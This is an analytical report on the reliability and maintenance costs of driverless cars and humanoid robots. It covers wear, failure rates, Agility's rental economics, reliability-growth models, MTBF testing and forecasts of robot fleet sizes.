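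Regulation, safety and money have held companies back more visibly. Cruise never recovered from the 2023 crash, and GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024, citing the time and resources needed to expand it. Waymo had to wait until August 2026 for the CPUC to approve its expansion to San Diego and Sacramento. Aurora put people back in its cabs within weeks of its first driverless runs because Paccar, which makes the trucks, asked it to.

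Upkeep may matter more as fleets grow. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that Waymo raised $5 billion of debt, partly to buy new cars, and wanted to double its fleet from 4,000 to 8,000 in the last ten weeks of 2026. The company can buy cars faster than it can find depot sites, connect chargers to the grid and train mechanics. It will also need enough roadside crews in each new city before it has many cars there to spread the cost over.

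Waymo's California figures for the third quarter of 2026 suggest that upkeep was not yet the main constraint. Its cars drove 18% more miles than in the previous quarter but gave 3% fewer rides, and the miles driven without a ride assigned rose by half. Some of that driving may have been preparation for new areas, but Waymo evidently had more working cars than its passengers needed for much of the summer.

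## Humanoid robots at work: wear, stoppages and service costs

A humanoid robot has a torso, two arms and usually two legs so that it can work in places built for people. It has many more moving parts to maintain than a driverless taxi. The H2, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, has 31 degrees of freedom, or roughly 31 powered joints, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Humanoids also walk, can fall over and carry their own batteries, unlike fixed factory arms.

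The Economist's November briefing, *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* (2026), suggests that humanoids may go into homes first. According to Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026), which summarises the magazine's reporting, they cannot yet replace workers in large numbers because their mechanisms are too unreliable, wear out too soon and cost too much. About 60% of humanoids work in data collection, research or entertainment.

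### What wears out

Walking can damage a humanoid robot's gearboxes. Leg motors spin fast but produce little torque, so the gearbox reduces the speed and increases the torque. When a foot lands, the shock drives the gearbox backwards, but the motor's rotor cannot change speed at once. A 100:1 gearbox multiplies the rotor's inertia at the joint by 100 squared, or 10,000. The gear teeth take the load, and repeated blows can chip or crack them. Designers can soften the shock with springs, or use a lower gear ratio and a larger motor, which adds weight.

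A robot that walks for half of an eight-hour shift, at 100 steps a minute, bends each knee 12,000 times a shift, or three million times in a year of 250 shifts. Reflex Robotics, a developer mentioned in Life.ru's summary, wants its joints to last for 20 million bends. At the walking rate above, a knee would reach that total in just under seven years on one shift a day, or a little over three years on two.

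Humanoid hands have little room for motors. Some designers put the motors in the forearm and move each finger with a tendon, a thin cable that runs over small pulleys. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes such hands on NEO, a home robot from 1X. Every bend flexes the cable's strands, which break sooner on smaller pulleys. Well before it breaks, the cable stretches, and the finger closes less than the software commands until someone tightens the cable or recalibrates the finger. A motor inside the finger needs no cable, but its tiny gears can strip if the finger jams. The roboticist Allison Okamura argues that hands need smaller, cheaper and more accurate motors and sensors that factories can mass-produce (Instrumental's *Humanoids are Hitting the Factory Floor. Is the Technology There?*).

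Power and data cables run through the shoulder, elbow and wrist, and flex whenever those joints move. Repeated bending hardens the copper until its strands snap one by one, so the connection usually becomes intermittent before it fails completely.

Motors also overheat. The heat in a motor's windings rises with the square of the current, and the current rises roughly in line with the force. Lifting a box that requires 50% more force therefore produces about 2.25 times as much heat. Holding the box still also heats the motors. If they get too hot, the robot has to slow down or stop.

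Batteries limit how long a humanoid can work at a stretch, and makers measure endurance in different ways. NEO runs for four hours on a charge, according to *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025). Unitree's H2 lasts about three hours. The company claims about eight for a newer version, the H2-X, but a caption in its promotional video describes this as standing time.

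A two-legged robot falls over when it loses power, whereas a fixed arm can lock its brakes and stay in place. If a robot of the H2's size (1.8 metres tall and 70 kg) topples, its centre of gravity drops by about 90 cm. The fall releases as much energy as dropping a 7 kg bowling ball from nine metres, enough to break the robot's hand or camera, or to injure somebody. The roboticist Rodney Brooks discusses the safety problems of walking two-legged robots in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*.

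Agility Robotics, an American company, has tried to reduce the danger of falls in the fifth version of its humanoid, Digit. *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* (Black, 2026) reports that the robot should put down its load and squat if it meets a safety situation it cannot interpret. Squatting is much safer than falling, but the robot still stops work, and somebody may have to restart it.

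### Broken parts and failed tasks

A humanoid robot can fail even when none of its parts are broken. If it drops a box out of reach, work stops just as it would if a gearbox cracked. Someone has to pick up the box, and preventing a repeat requires better software rather than a mechanical repair.

Observers disagree about which problem holds humanoids back. Scientific American blames a lack of physical intuition rather than hardware. Industry executives in China similarly told the news site bdnews24 that the machines struggle when a task departs from programmed routines (*China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026)). Matt Culver, a mechanical engineer, told Instrumental that hardware is the limiting factor. Both views could be right at different stages of development, because a robot that fails at its task every few minutes will not run unattended long enough to show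 how soon its gearboxes wear out.

In *Demonstrating Mobile Manipulation in the Wild*, Bajracharya, Borders and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly small errors add up. They sent a two-armed robot on wheels into a real grocery store at night to collect 20 items, chosen at random from about 1,000, and bring them back in a basket. They ran six five-night tests over 18 months. An operator could stop the robot in an emergency but not help it.

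In the last test, the robot completed 35.7% of its runs. A run counted as complete if the robot went to all 20 items, tried to pick each one and returned, even if it picked none. It retrieved 28.9% of the items on its lists, up from 8.9% three months earlier. The team had made the task easier by leaving out glass, fresh produce, refrigerated goods and anything over 4.5 kg.

A robot's run could take half an hour and involve hundreds of actions, such as planning a movement, driving or grasping. If each action succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of completing 103 of them without a failure is about 36%. At ten actions a minute, the robot performs 600 an hour, and the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99^600, or about 0.2%. If every failed action counts as a robot failure, the mean time between failures (MTBF) is ten minutes.

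| Success per action | Mean time between failed actions | Chance of an unaided hour | Chance of an unaided 8-hour shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 minutes | 0.2% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 55% | 0.8% |
| 99.99% | 17 hours | 94% | 62% |
| 99.999% | 167 hours | 99.4% | 95% |

The table assumes that errors are independent and that any error ends the run. In practice, a robot can often try again. If it notices and corrects nine in ten errors by itself, a 99% success rate per action is as good as 99.9% without recovery. But a second attempt can fail for the same reason as the first, for example if a bag is caught on its hook.

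Bajracharya and colleagues found that their robot did much better in a mock store than in the real one, partly because the team had unconsciously tuned it to the mock store. They also concluded that resetting a stuck robot isn't workable outside the laboratory because it takes a person, which partly defeats the purpose of an autonomous machine.

Software has improved since then. *Rewolucja w autonomii robotów humanoidalnych. AI osiąga 90% skuteczności w złożonych misjach* (Wojciechowska, 2026) reports that a system from Flexion Robotics completes 90% of complex missions. In a demonstration described in eWeek's *Flexion Reflect v1.0 Shows Why Humanoid Robot Software Matters* (2026), a modified Unitree humanoid followed a single spoken or written instruction to fetch a parcel of snacks by stairs and lift, unpack it and put the contents in a drawer. If a mission takes 100 actions, a 90% success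 rate implies that about 99.9% of actions succeed, counting errors the robot corrects as successes. If the mission also takes ten minutes, the robot needs help about once every 100 minutes. A person who spends five minutes on each failure could look after at most 20 such robots.

Videos are weaker evidence than success rates. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, notes that a video may show the one success in 100 attempts, or a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot handles poorly. A success rate, in turn, needs to specify what counts as an attempt. A December 2026 headline in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* credited the developer RoboForce with 99.9% success. If that figure is per grasp, a robot making ten grasps a minute would fail every 100 minutes on average, but if it is per ten-minute job, the robot would fail about every 167 hours.

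### Hours worked in factories, warehouses and shops

In 2024 Figure 02, a humanoid made by the Californian company Figure, spent several weeks placing sheet-metal parts in fixtures at BMW's factory in South Carolina (CollisionWeek's *BMW Successfully Tests Humanoid Robots at South Carolina Manufacturing Plant* (2024)). A longer deployment followed, for which Figure reports six months of daily running and more than 1,250 operating hours (*F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*).

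The forearm failed more often than any other part. Figure attributes this to tight packaging, heat and the need for three degrees of freedom, and says the experience influenced the design of its next model, Figure 03. The forearm packs motors, electronics and moving cables into a narrow space, so it combines several of the causes of wear in a humanoid.

Figure describes the hardware failures as "minimal", which is hard to convert into a rate. Two failures in 1,250 hours would give a mean time between failures of 625 hours, and ten would give 125. The 30,000 cars average about 24 per operating hour, which suggests a steady pace, but the total doesn't show how often a person stepped in. Assembly Magazine notes that Figure did not share data on how well the robots met their performance goals. The 1,250 hours equal only about seven months of single shifts, too few to show when parts wear out.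 BMW expanded its humanoid tests in South Carolina and Leipzig in 2026, according to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026).

Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, writes that Digit has run for a total of more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites. That is about 50 times the hours Figure's robots ran at BMW. The customers include the parts maker Schaeffler, Toyota's Canadian manufacturing company and the warehouse operator GXO, according to Verdict.

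But calculating MTBF from total hours requires a count of failures, and the hours show little about wear without the number of robots. Five robots that each ran for 13,000 hours would have tested their gearboxes much harder than 65 robots that each ran for 1,000. The hours also come from earlier versions of Digit, since customers will not receive the fifth version until the first half of 2027.

In *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems*, presented at a conference in March 2026, Agility engineers Bogle and Corpuz ranked shortening repair time above preventing failures. That makes sense when parts fail for many reasons, because quicker repair raises availability whatever the cause. They also treated the network as a source of failure. A robot moving around a warehouse passes in and out of good Wi-Fi coverage, and a fault in the cloud software that directs the robots can affect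 many of them at once. Agility also has to manage chargers and safety systems, so a site can stop even when all its robots are in working order.

In a trial at a Shanghai convenience store, six G2 robots from the Chinese company AGIBOT completed 1,730 tasks in 24 hours, according to sponsored content on The Robot Report. If all six worked throughout, each averaged one task every five minutes. The count does not include any failed tasks or show whether staff helped. The G2 moves on wheels, so the trial did not test legs. The trial was also short for observing breakdowns. Even if each robot had a mean time between failures of only 144 hours, there would be a 37% chance that none of the six would break down in 24 hours.

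China accounted for more than 97% of the world's humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, according to Black. The Economist's *China will struggle to make money from humanoid robots* reports that up to 70% of those made in China in that period, or around 13,000 machines, may have gone to training centres that collect data for robot software, rather than to ordinary factory work. Most of these centres have state backing, and local officials can use them to support demand for locally built robots.

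Worldwide humanoid shipments rose to more than 16,000 in the third quarter, and theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth, according to HumanoidMegaHub. A robot that greets visitors can break down without holding up a production line, so shipment figures are weak evidence that humanoids are reliable enough for factories. But the training centres could eventually provide good data on wear, because they run thousands of similar robots in one place, with staff who can record each fault.

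### The upkeep assumed in Agility's filing

Agility went public in November 2026. Its filing of 4 September, made to prepare for the listing, sets out what the company expects Digit's fifth version to earn and cost. Customers can rent or buy the robot (Crowe). *Agility Robotics*, an investor's analysis (Sankar, 2026), gives Agility's own costs.

| | Rented | Bought |
|---|---|---|
| Price at the start | $25,000 for deployment | $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment |
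| Continuing charge | $8,500 a month, including maintenance | $36,000 a year for software and maintenance |
| Customer pays over five years | $535,000 | $400,000 |
| Agility spends over five years | $240,000 | $240,000 |

The $240,000 consists of about $150,000 for materials, $15,000 for delivery and installation, and $15,000 a year for servicing. Black gives a lower materials cost of $125,000, but his figure is for the fourth version of Digit, while Sankar's $150,000 is for the fifth at its commercial launch. Black sees a mismatch between the $100,000 a year that customers will pay and the higher cost of building the robot. But Agility collects the rent every year, so the gap is a problem only if the robot does not last or the customer returns it early.

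The service budget depends on Digit being fairly reliable. If each failure costs $500 in labour, travel and parts, $15,000 covers 30 failures a year. A robot working two shifts a day, five days a week, is on duty for 4,160 hours a year, so it would need a mean time between failures (MTBF) of about 140 hours to stay within budget, and longer if the budget also has to cover software support and preventive maintenance. An MTBF of 46 hours would triple the repair bill to $45,000. Even 46 hours is nearly twice the 24 hours that Carlson and colleagues recorded for field robots in 2004, although Digit works on much easier ground.

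The five-year life is also an assumption. In 2025 Agility wrote down $2.8 million of property and equipment. This category consists mainly of deployed robots and stood at $15.9 million at the end of the year. The filing doesn't identify the assets that lost value, but Sankar suspects that Agility retired earlier robots before they reached five years. If so, they may have become obsolete rather than worn out, but the owner would lose the remaining years of service either way.

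Agility's income so far provides little evidence about rented robots. The company earned $213,349 in 2025 from deployment and professional services, the category that includes any rent. Even if all of that had been rent, it would have covered only about 25 months for one robot at $8,500 a month. A customer has since ordered 1,000 robots on a three-year contract worth more than $300 million, but the order depends on Agility meeting milestones and specifications.

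### Cost per hour

Digit's fifth version needs nine minutes of charging for every 90 minutes of work, so its availability cannot exceed 90/99, or 91%, even if it never fails. Suppose it also breaks down once every 100 working hours and each repair takes four hours. For every 100 hours of work, it would then spend ten hours charging and four under repair, and its availability would be 88%.

Black compares the charging stops to a worker taking a smoking break every hour and a half. They add up to 44 minutes in an eight-hour shift, not much more than many people's breaks, and a warehouse with 11 robots can keep ten working. The effect on the battery may matter more. A robot working two shifts a day would charge about 2,500 times a year. Lithium-ion batteries typically last several hundred to a few thousand full charges, so Digit may need several batteries in five years unless each charge replaces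 only a small part of the battery's capacity.

At $8,500 a month, a customer that uses the robot for one shift a day pays $49 an hour. Running two shifts lowers this to about $25, or $27 if hours spent charging are excluded. The deployment fee adds another $2 an hour over a three-year contract. Sankar puts the full cost of a warehouse worker at $24 to $28 an hour, so the robot roughly breaks even on two shifts if it works as fast as a person and needs no help. Moving half as many boxes would double the cost per box.

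A customer that rents a robot pays the same fee no matter how soon it wears out, so Agility bears most of that risk. The next table shows Agility's cost per scheduled hour if the robot lasts two years instead of five, if servicing costs $45,000 a year instead of $15,000, or both. The last column assumes materials cost $30,000, the company's target once it builds 10,000 robots a year. The figures exclude research, sales and interest.

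| Assumption | $150,000 robot, one shift | $150,000 robot, two shifts | $30,000 robot, two shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agility's assumptions | $23 | $12 | $6 |
| Two-year life | $47 | $23 | $9 |
| Triple service cost | $38 | $19 | $13 |
| Both | $61 | $31 | $16 |

The table uses the same yearly service cost for one shift and two. This makes the two-shift figures look better than they should, because a robot that runs twice as long will fail about twice as often.

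If each rented robot lasted only two years, Agility would collect $229,000 from it and spend $195,000, leaving $34,000 instead of the planned $295,000. If servicing also cost three times as much, Agility would lose $26,000 on each robot. A customer that bought its robot would bear the cost of a short life. For a robot working two shifts, the customer's cost would rise from $19 an hour over five years to $35 an hour over two. Agility would still have to pay part of the cost of expensive repairs, because the customer's payment of $36,000 a year would not cover a $45,000 service bill.

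### How upkeep could become cheaper

Parts should become cheaper as production grows. Agility expects its materials cost per robot to fall to $75,000 at 1,000 robots a year and $30,000 at 10,000. Some other humanoids already sell for less, with NEO priced at $20,000 and the H2 listed at $29,900, but they differ from Digit in strength and purpose, so their prices do not show what a warehouse robot will cost.

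A robot's price affects whether a short working life or high service costs matter more. For the $150,000 robot in the table, a two-year life adds more to the hourly cost than a tripled service bill. For the $30,000 robot, the tripled service bill adds more, because two years of servicing at Agility's planned rate cost as much as the materials for a new one. An owner would then have good reason to scrap robots that need expensive repairs. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* argues that large-scale deployment requires "radical cost reduction", sustained uptime, safety without fences, and greater dexterity and mobility.

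Designers can also shorten stoppages by making limbs easy to swap. If a forearm fails every 250 hours and the robot then waits 48 hours for a specialist, the robot's availability is 84%. If a warehouse worker can fit a spare in half an hour, availability rises to 99.8%, although the specialist still has to repair the broken forearm later. The connectors must carry power and data reliably after many swaps, and the robot may have to recalibrate its hand each time.

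Recovery from errors may improve fastest, because it depends largely on software. A developer that teaches one robot to pick up a dropped box can send the same skill to the whole fleet overnight. People would then have to step in less often, but the robots would also keep moving for longer, so their gearboxes and tendons would wear out sooner.

The Economist's briefing suggests that homes are in some ways an easier place to start. A robot that does chores for two hours a day runs for 730 hours a year, so even an MTBF of 730 hours means only about one breakdown a year. Over five years, a $20,000 robot would cost about $5.50 per hour of use, and one $500 repair visit a year would add about 70 cents. Laundry can usually wait while the robot tries again. But Merritt reports that NEO still needs human help with chores, and a household has no technician or spare robot. A household also can't fence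 off its kitchen, so a fall is more likely to hurt someone there than in a warehouse that keeps people away from its robots.

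## How reliability improves and how much testing proves it

Agility can keep to its service budget for Digit only if the robot runs for about 140 hours between failures. If a new robot runs for only 50, repairs alone will not raise that figure, because replacing a cracked gear with an identical one leaves the robot as likely to fail as before. Engineers have to change the gear, the way the factory makes it, or the way people use and maintain the robot. The Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), a handbook for weapons programmes, calls such a change a fix, as opposed to a repair. *Reliability growth* is the rise in MTBF as engineers find failures in testing or use and make fixes to prevent them.

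### The test-find-fix cycle

Engineers run a prototype until something fails, then take it apart and look for the cause. If a cable has snapped in a robot arm's elbow, they may find that a clamp makes it bend too sharply. They move the clamp, replace the cable and resume the test to see whether the new cable lasts and whether moving the clamp causes a different fault.

The early rounds of testing bring the largest gains because the most frequent faults usually appear first, as the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) explains. A fault that occurs every 50 hours on average will almost certainly appear within two weeks of continuous running. One that occurs every 5,000 hours will take an average of seven months to appear, and fixing it will prevent only a hundredth as many failures as fixing the first.

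Few programmes can stop a test after every failure. They usually repair the prototype, carry on and save many of the fixes for a break between test phases. According to the handbook, late fixes tend to be less effective because less testing remains to catch the ones that don't work. The cycle of finding and fixing faults continues after a machine enters service and probably explains part of the fall in the Predator's mishap rate.

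### Growth curves

In 1964 the engineer James Duane published an analysis of failures in development tests of aircraft equipment. His data covered five types of system, including generators and a jet engine, according to *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*. When he plotted total failures against total test hours on logarithmic scales, the points lay close to a straight line, which means that they followed a power law:

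Failures in the first T hours = k × T^(1 − α)

MTBF after T hours = T^α / (k × (1 − α))

Here k depends on how unreliable the machine was at the start, and α is the growth exponent. If α is zero, the MTBF never changes. Larry Crow later turned Duane's line into a statistical model in which failures arrive at random but at a falling average rate, so analysts can calculate how uncertain their estimates are. Engineers call it the Crow-AMSAA model, after the US Army agency that popularised it.

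In an example from NIST, a machine fails eight times in a 1,500-hour test, first after 33 hours and last after 1,499. Dividing hours by failures gives a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 187.5 hours, but that average includes the early period, when the machine failed more often. With a growth exponent of 0.437, the model's estimate of the MTBF at the end of the test is 187.5/(1 − 0.437), or 333 hours.

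Because MTBF rises as T^α, doubling it means multiplying the accumulated hours by 2^(1/α). The table uses the lowest, average and highest exponents that the handbook gives for past systems measured by time or distance, and a round value of 0.4.

| Growth exponent | Total hours needed to double the MTBF | Total hours needed for a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 (lowest) | 20 times | 22,000 times |
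| 0.34 (average) | 7.7 times | 870 times |
| 0.4 | 5.7 times | 316 times |
| 0.53 (highest) | 3.7 times | 77 times |

Other sources give similar ranges. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* gives typical industry values of 0.3 to 0.6, and a NASA note, *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling*, gives 0.2 to 0.6. The robot that starts at 50 hours would need 13 times its accumulated test hours to reach 140 with an exponent of 0.4.

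### Why growth stops

The power law has no upper limit, but the NASA note observes that growth more often stops during a test than continues to the end. Engineers leave some faults alone, such as those in a bought-in computer that they cannot redesign. Their fixes also rarely remove a fault completely. In the handbook's historical data, a fix cut the rate of the failure it addressed by 70% on average. These two limits set a ceiling:

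Highest attainable MTBF = initial MTBF / (1 − share of failures addressed × average effectiveness of fixes)

If engineers address the causes of 95% of the initial failures, and their fixes are 70% effective, MTBF can rise to at most about three times its initial value. The 50-hour robot could reach 149 hours, but only after all those faults had appeared. It could not reach 500 hours however long the test lasted, although the power law alone implies that it eventually would.

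Past programmes fit this calculation fairly well. Systems in the handbook's data started at 30% of their mature MTBF on average, and none started below 15%. The MTBF therefore rose a little more than threefold in a typical programme and less than sevenfold in any programme. Larger improvements require a better initial design, or a series of new designs like those that raised the MTBF of factory arms from hundreds of hours to a claimed 40,000 or more.

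MTBF can also fall while engineers are removing faults. In the National Research Council's example, engineers test and fix a system in the cold, then find different faults when they test it in the heat. Adding new functions can also lower MTBF. The council accepts growth models for planning tests and, if their assumptions hold, for tracking progress. It does not support using them for prediction without thorough validation, which it expects would usually show that they fail to predict reliability beyond the very near future.

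### Proving an MTBF

A buyer may want proof that a machine has reached its target. The simplest test is to run the machine for a set time and pass it only if nothing fails. At a constant failure rate, the chance of passing a test of T hours is exp(−T / MTBF). For 90% confidence, the test has to be long enough that a machine exactly at the target would pass only 10% of the time:

exp(−T / target MTBF) = 0.10, so T = 2.3 × target MTBF

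For 95% confidence, the multiple is 3.0.

The formula also gives the MTBF that a passed test demonstrates. One engine that passes the US Navy's 720-hour test demonstrates an MTBF of 720/2.3, or about 313 hours, at 90% confidence. An engine with that MTBF would have only a 10% chance of running another 30 days without failure. A 90% chance requires an MTBF of about 6,800 hours, and demonstrating that would take 22 engines of the same design, each passing on the first attempt. The Navy's six passes cannot simply be added together, because the engines differ and a list of passes leaves out any failed attempts.

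A test that allows no failures is short, but it often rejects reliable machines. Allowing a few failures makes the test longer but less likely to reject them. The next table, calculated for 90% confidence, shows how reliable a machine has to be to have an 80% chance of passing.

| Failures allowed | Test length (multiple of target MTBF) | True MTBF needed for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
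| 0 | 2.3 | 10.3 times the target |
| 1 | 3.9 | 4.7 times |
| 2 | 5.3 | 3.5 times |
| 5 | 9.3 | 2.4 times |

A developer therefore has to aim for reliability well above the buyer's requirement. The handbook reports that an unacceptably high percentage of US defence systems have missed their reliability requirements in operational tests, and attributes this to designs that were too unreliable when development testing began.

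If the failure rate is constant, testers can pool hours from several machines, so 100 robots can complete a 2,300-hour test in less than a day. Testers cannot use this result, or any other pooled MTBF, to assess wear-out.

### Driverless miles and the US fatality rate

Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US road fatality rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 92 million. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive 3.0 times that distance, or 275 million miles, without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

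Waymo has since driven further than that, mainly by building a much larger fleet. Its total had passed 300 million autonomous miles by late October 2026, as Fraga (2026) reports in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*, and it adds about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). But the 275 million figure applies only if nobody died in a crash that counts, which a mileage total does not show. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, which Waymo would reach around mid-2027 at its current pace, and two would raise it to about 578 million. Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles in December, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the total may include supervised driving.

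Measuring the fatality rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate its fatality rate to within 20%. About 96 people would die over that distance. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need more than 40 years to drive that far. With five times as many cars, it would need between eight and nine years.

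Injuries are common enough to measure now. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 230 in 300 million miles, enough to estimate an injury rate to within about 13%.

These calculations treat all the miles as a test of one unchanging car on typical roads. Waymo's software has changed many times, so its early miles are weaker evidence about the current version. The national fatality rate includes motorcycles, lorries and rural roads. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, criticises comparing low-risk driving with averages that include high-risk conditions, and argues that average rates can hide concentrated risks, such as negligent driving in particular situations.

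### What a large fleet changes

Ten thousand robots working 16 hours a day log 160,000 hours daily. A fault that occurs once in a million hours will appear in the fleet about every six days, whereas a single robot would take 171 years on average to encounter it. If a developer has tested ten robots for six months at 16 hours a day, and the growth exponent is 0.4, a tenfold rise in MTBF would take those ten robots more than 150 years. The fleet would log the necessary hours in about two months.

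Engineers could not keep up with that pace, because they would still need time to find the cause of each fault, design a fix and check it. The ceiling on growth would also still apply. A company that collects failures faster than it can investigate them gains little from a larger fleet.

Even a very large fleet can miss problems that occur only in particular conditions. Driving on city streets, for example, does little to test how a car handles lane closures at 65 mph. In November 2026 Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides across the United States after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). The company had resumed freeway driving less than four months earlier.

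Progress can also be hard to see in a fleet that has already driven many miles. Waymo's rate of long stops with remote assistance in California did not improve between the second and third quarters of 2026. Going from 250 million to 300 million miles adds only 20% to the total, which at an exponent of 0.4 would lengthen the interval between stops by about 8%. One flat quarter is therefore weak evidence that the cars have stopped improving.

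Wear-out takes calendar time to appear, however large the fleet is. If a gearbox lasts 20,000 hours, a robot working 16 hours a day will reach that age after about three and a half years. By then the owner may have 10,000 robots with the same gearbox. If all the gearboxes wear out within six months of each other, technicians will have to replace about 55 a day. The owner can get some warning by running a few robots around the clock, because they would reach 20,000 hours more than a year before the rest.

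A company can send a software fix to its whole fleet overnight, but technicians have to install a hardware fix on each machine. If a new elbow takes two hours to fit, 10,000 robots need 20,000 hours of labour, or 50 working days for 50 technicians. Some lessons from experience are therefore expensive to apply to machines already built. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) begins with the need for several kinds of sensor. A company that reached the same conclusion after building thousands of cars with only cameras would have to refit them or retire them early.

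A new model also makes part of the old model's record obsolete. When Figure redesigned its robot's forearm after the BMW deployment, the hours on the old forearm were no longer direct evidence about the new one. Hours on any joints the robot kept would still count, as long as the new forearm did not put more load on them. The Defense Department handbook advises starting a new growth curve only when the test environment introduces a new set of faults, or when the engineering effort amounts to a new programme. A humanoid that moves from a dry warehouse to a building site would probably meet the first condition even if none of its parts changed.

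### Accelerated life tests

Engineers can speed up some kinds of wear by increasing the stress that causes it. A common method for electronics is to run them hot, because many chemical reactions that degrade materials go faster at higher temperatures. The usual formula is:

Acceleration = exp[(E / k) × (1 / normal temperature − 1 / test temperature)]

Temperatures are in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the reaction responds to heat. For an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a part that normally runs at 40°C ages about 26 times as fast at 85°C, so six weeks in the oven equal about three years of use. For ball bearings, engineers increase the load instead. Life falls roughly with the cube of the load, so doubling the load cuts life to about an eighth.

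FANUC's claim of eight maintenance-free years for its CRX arms rests on tests of this general kind. Their weakness is that engineers have to know in advance what will wear the part out. An oven speeds up a chemical reaction inside a capacitor, but it also keeps the circuit board dry, so an oven test would miss the corrosion that condensation causes on contacts in a cold store. Too much stress can also cause failures that wouldn't happen in use, such as melting a plastic clip that would have lasted for decades at room temperature.

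An error in the activation energy also has a large effect on the estimate. If the true value is 0.5 electronvolts instead of 0.7, the part ages only about ten times as fast in the oven, and six weeks there equal little more than one year of normal aging. Developers therefore need some machines that have aged at the normal rate.

### What AI can add

Fault-prediction software checks readings such as motor current, vibration and temperature for signs of trouble. It lets a technician order a new gearbox and choose a convenient time to fit it, though it does not make the old one last longer. Suppose 1,000 robots each work 16 hours a day with an MTBF of 1,000 hours, so about 16 fail daily. Software that predicts 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of the robots each day would give about 13 correct warnings and ten false alarms a day.

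If the MTBF rose to 10,000 hours, the same software would still give ten false alarms a day, but only one or two correct warnings. A vendor's claim to predict 80% of failures is therefore hard to judge without knowing the false-alarm rate and the machines' MTBF. ABB's service for setting maintenance intervals from each robot's own data raises the similar question of whether those robots fail less often, or need less labour, than similar robots on a good fixed schedule. Better scheduling alone can achieve a lot, as the Army found with its Chinook helicopters.

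Faster diagnosis may cut labour by a larger percentage than downtime. If a technician spends an hour finding a fault and an hour fixing it, but the part takes 22 hours to arrive, software that halves the search time cuts the technician's work by 25% and the downtime by only 2%. The saving in downtime is much larger when spares are in stock and the fault is unfamiliar, like the control-cabinet fault that stopped one of Jones's production systems for 172 hours.

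AI software can also reduce failures in which no part breaks. Bajracharya and colleagues' grocery robot more than tripled its retrieval rate in three months, and Flexion reports much higher success on different tasks, but neither result measures how long a motor or gearbox lasts.

Simulation helps most once engineers know what to simulate. After a car has trouble in one construction zone, they can generate thousands of others with different cones, lighting and traffic, and test each new version of the software on all of them. Simulated miles help prove the software safe only to the extent that it makes the same mistakes in the simulator as on the road.

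In design, AI could raise the highest MTBF that reliability growth can reach. If better analysis of root causes made fixes 85% effective instead of 70%, and engineers still addressed 95% of failures, that limit would rise from about three times the initial MTBF to about five. A better first design would also raise the initial MTBF. Neither improvement would shorten the final test. A gearbox designed by AI to have an MTBF of 100,000 hours would still need 230,000 hours of running without a failure to demonstrate it at 90% confidence, the same as one designed by people.

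## What the record implies for forecasts of AI in physical work

Most forecasts of robot numbers start from how many robots factories could build. The number in service also depends on how long each one lasts. If output stays constant, a fleet grows until as many robots retire each year as factories build:

Fleet size = robots built per year × service life in years

At a production rate of 10,000 robots a year, the fleet levels off at 50,000 if each robot lasts five years, and at 20,000 if each lasts two. With 80% availability, only 40,000 of the 50,000 could work at any moment.

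Factory robots last long enough for modest sales to build up a large fleet. Sales have stayed at roughly 500,000 a year since 2021, according to Deloitte. The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* reports about 4.7 million robots in operation in 2024, more than nine years of sales at that rate. If robots lasted only two years, the same sales would support a fleet of about one million.

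Rapid growth in shipments hides how quickly robots wear out. Bank of America expects humanoid shipments to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, according to Fortune (2026). At a steady growth rate, shipments over the five years would total about 2.4 million. Even if each robot lasted only two years, about 1.8 million would still be in service at the end of 2030, because most would have shipped in the previous two years. If shipments then stayed at 1.2 million a year, they would eventually sustain a fleet of six million robots with a five-year life, but only 2.4 million with a two-year life.

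### When robots build robots

Some forecasters expect robots to take over the work of making more robots. The fleet could then grow exponentially:

Growth rate per year = (robots built per working robot per year × availability) − 1 / service life

An estimate of how many robots each working robot can build has to count the labor in the whole supply chain. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, reports that Agility plans to employ 500 people at a factory with a target of 10,000 humanoids a year, or 20 per worker. That figure leaves out the people who mine the metal, cut the gears and put up the building.

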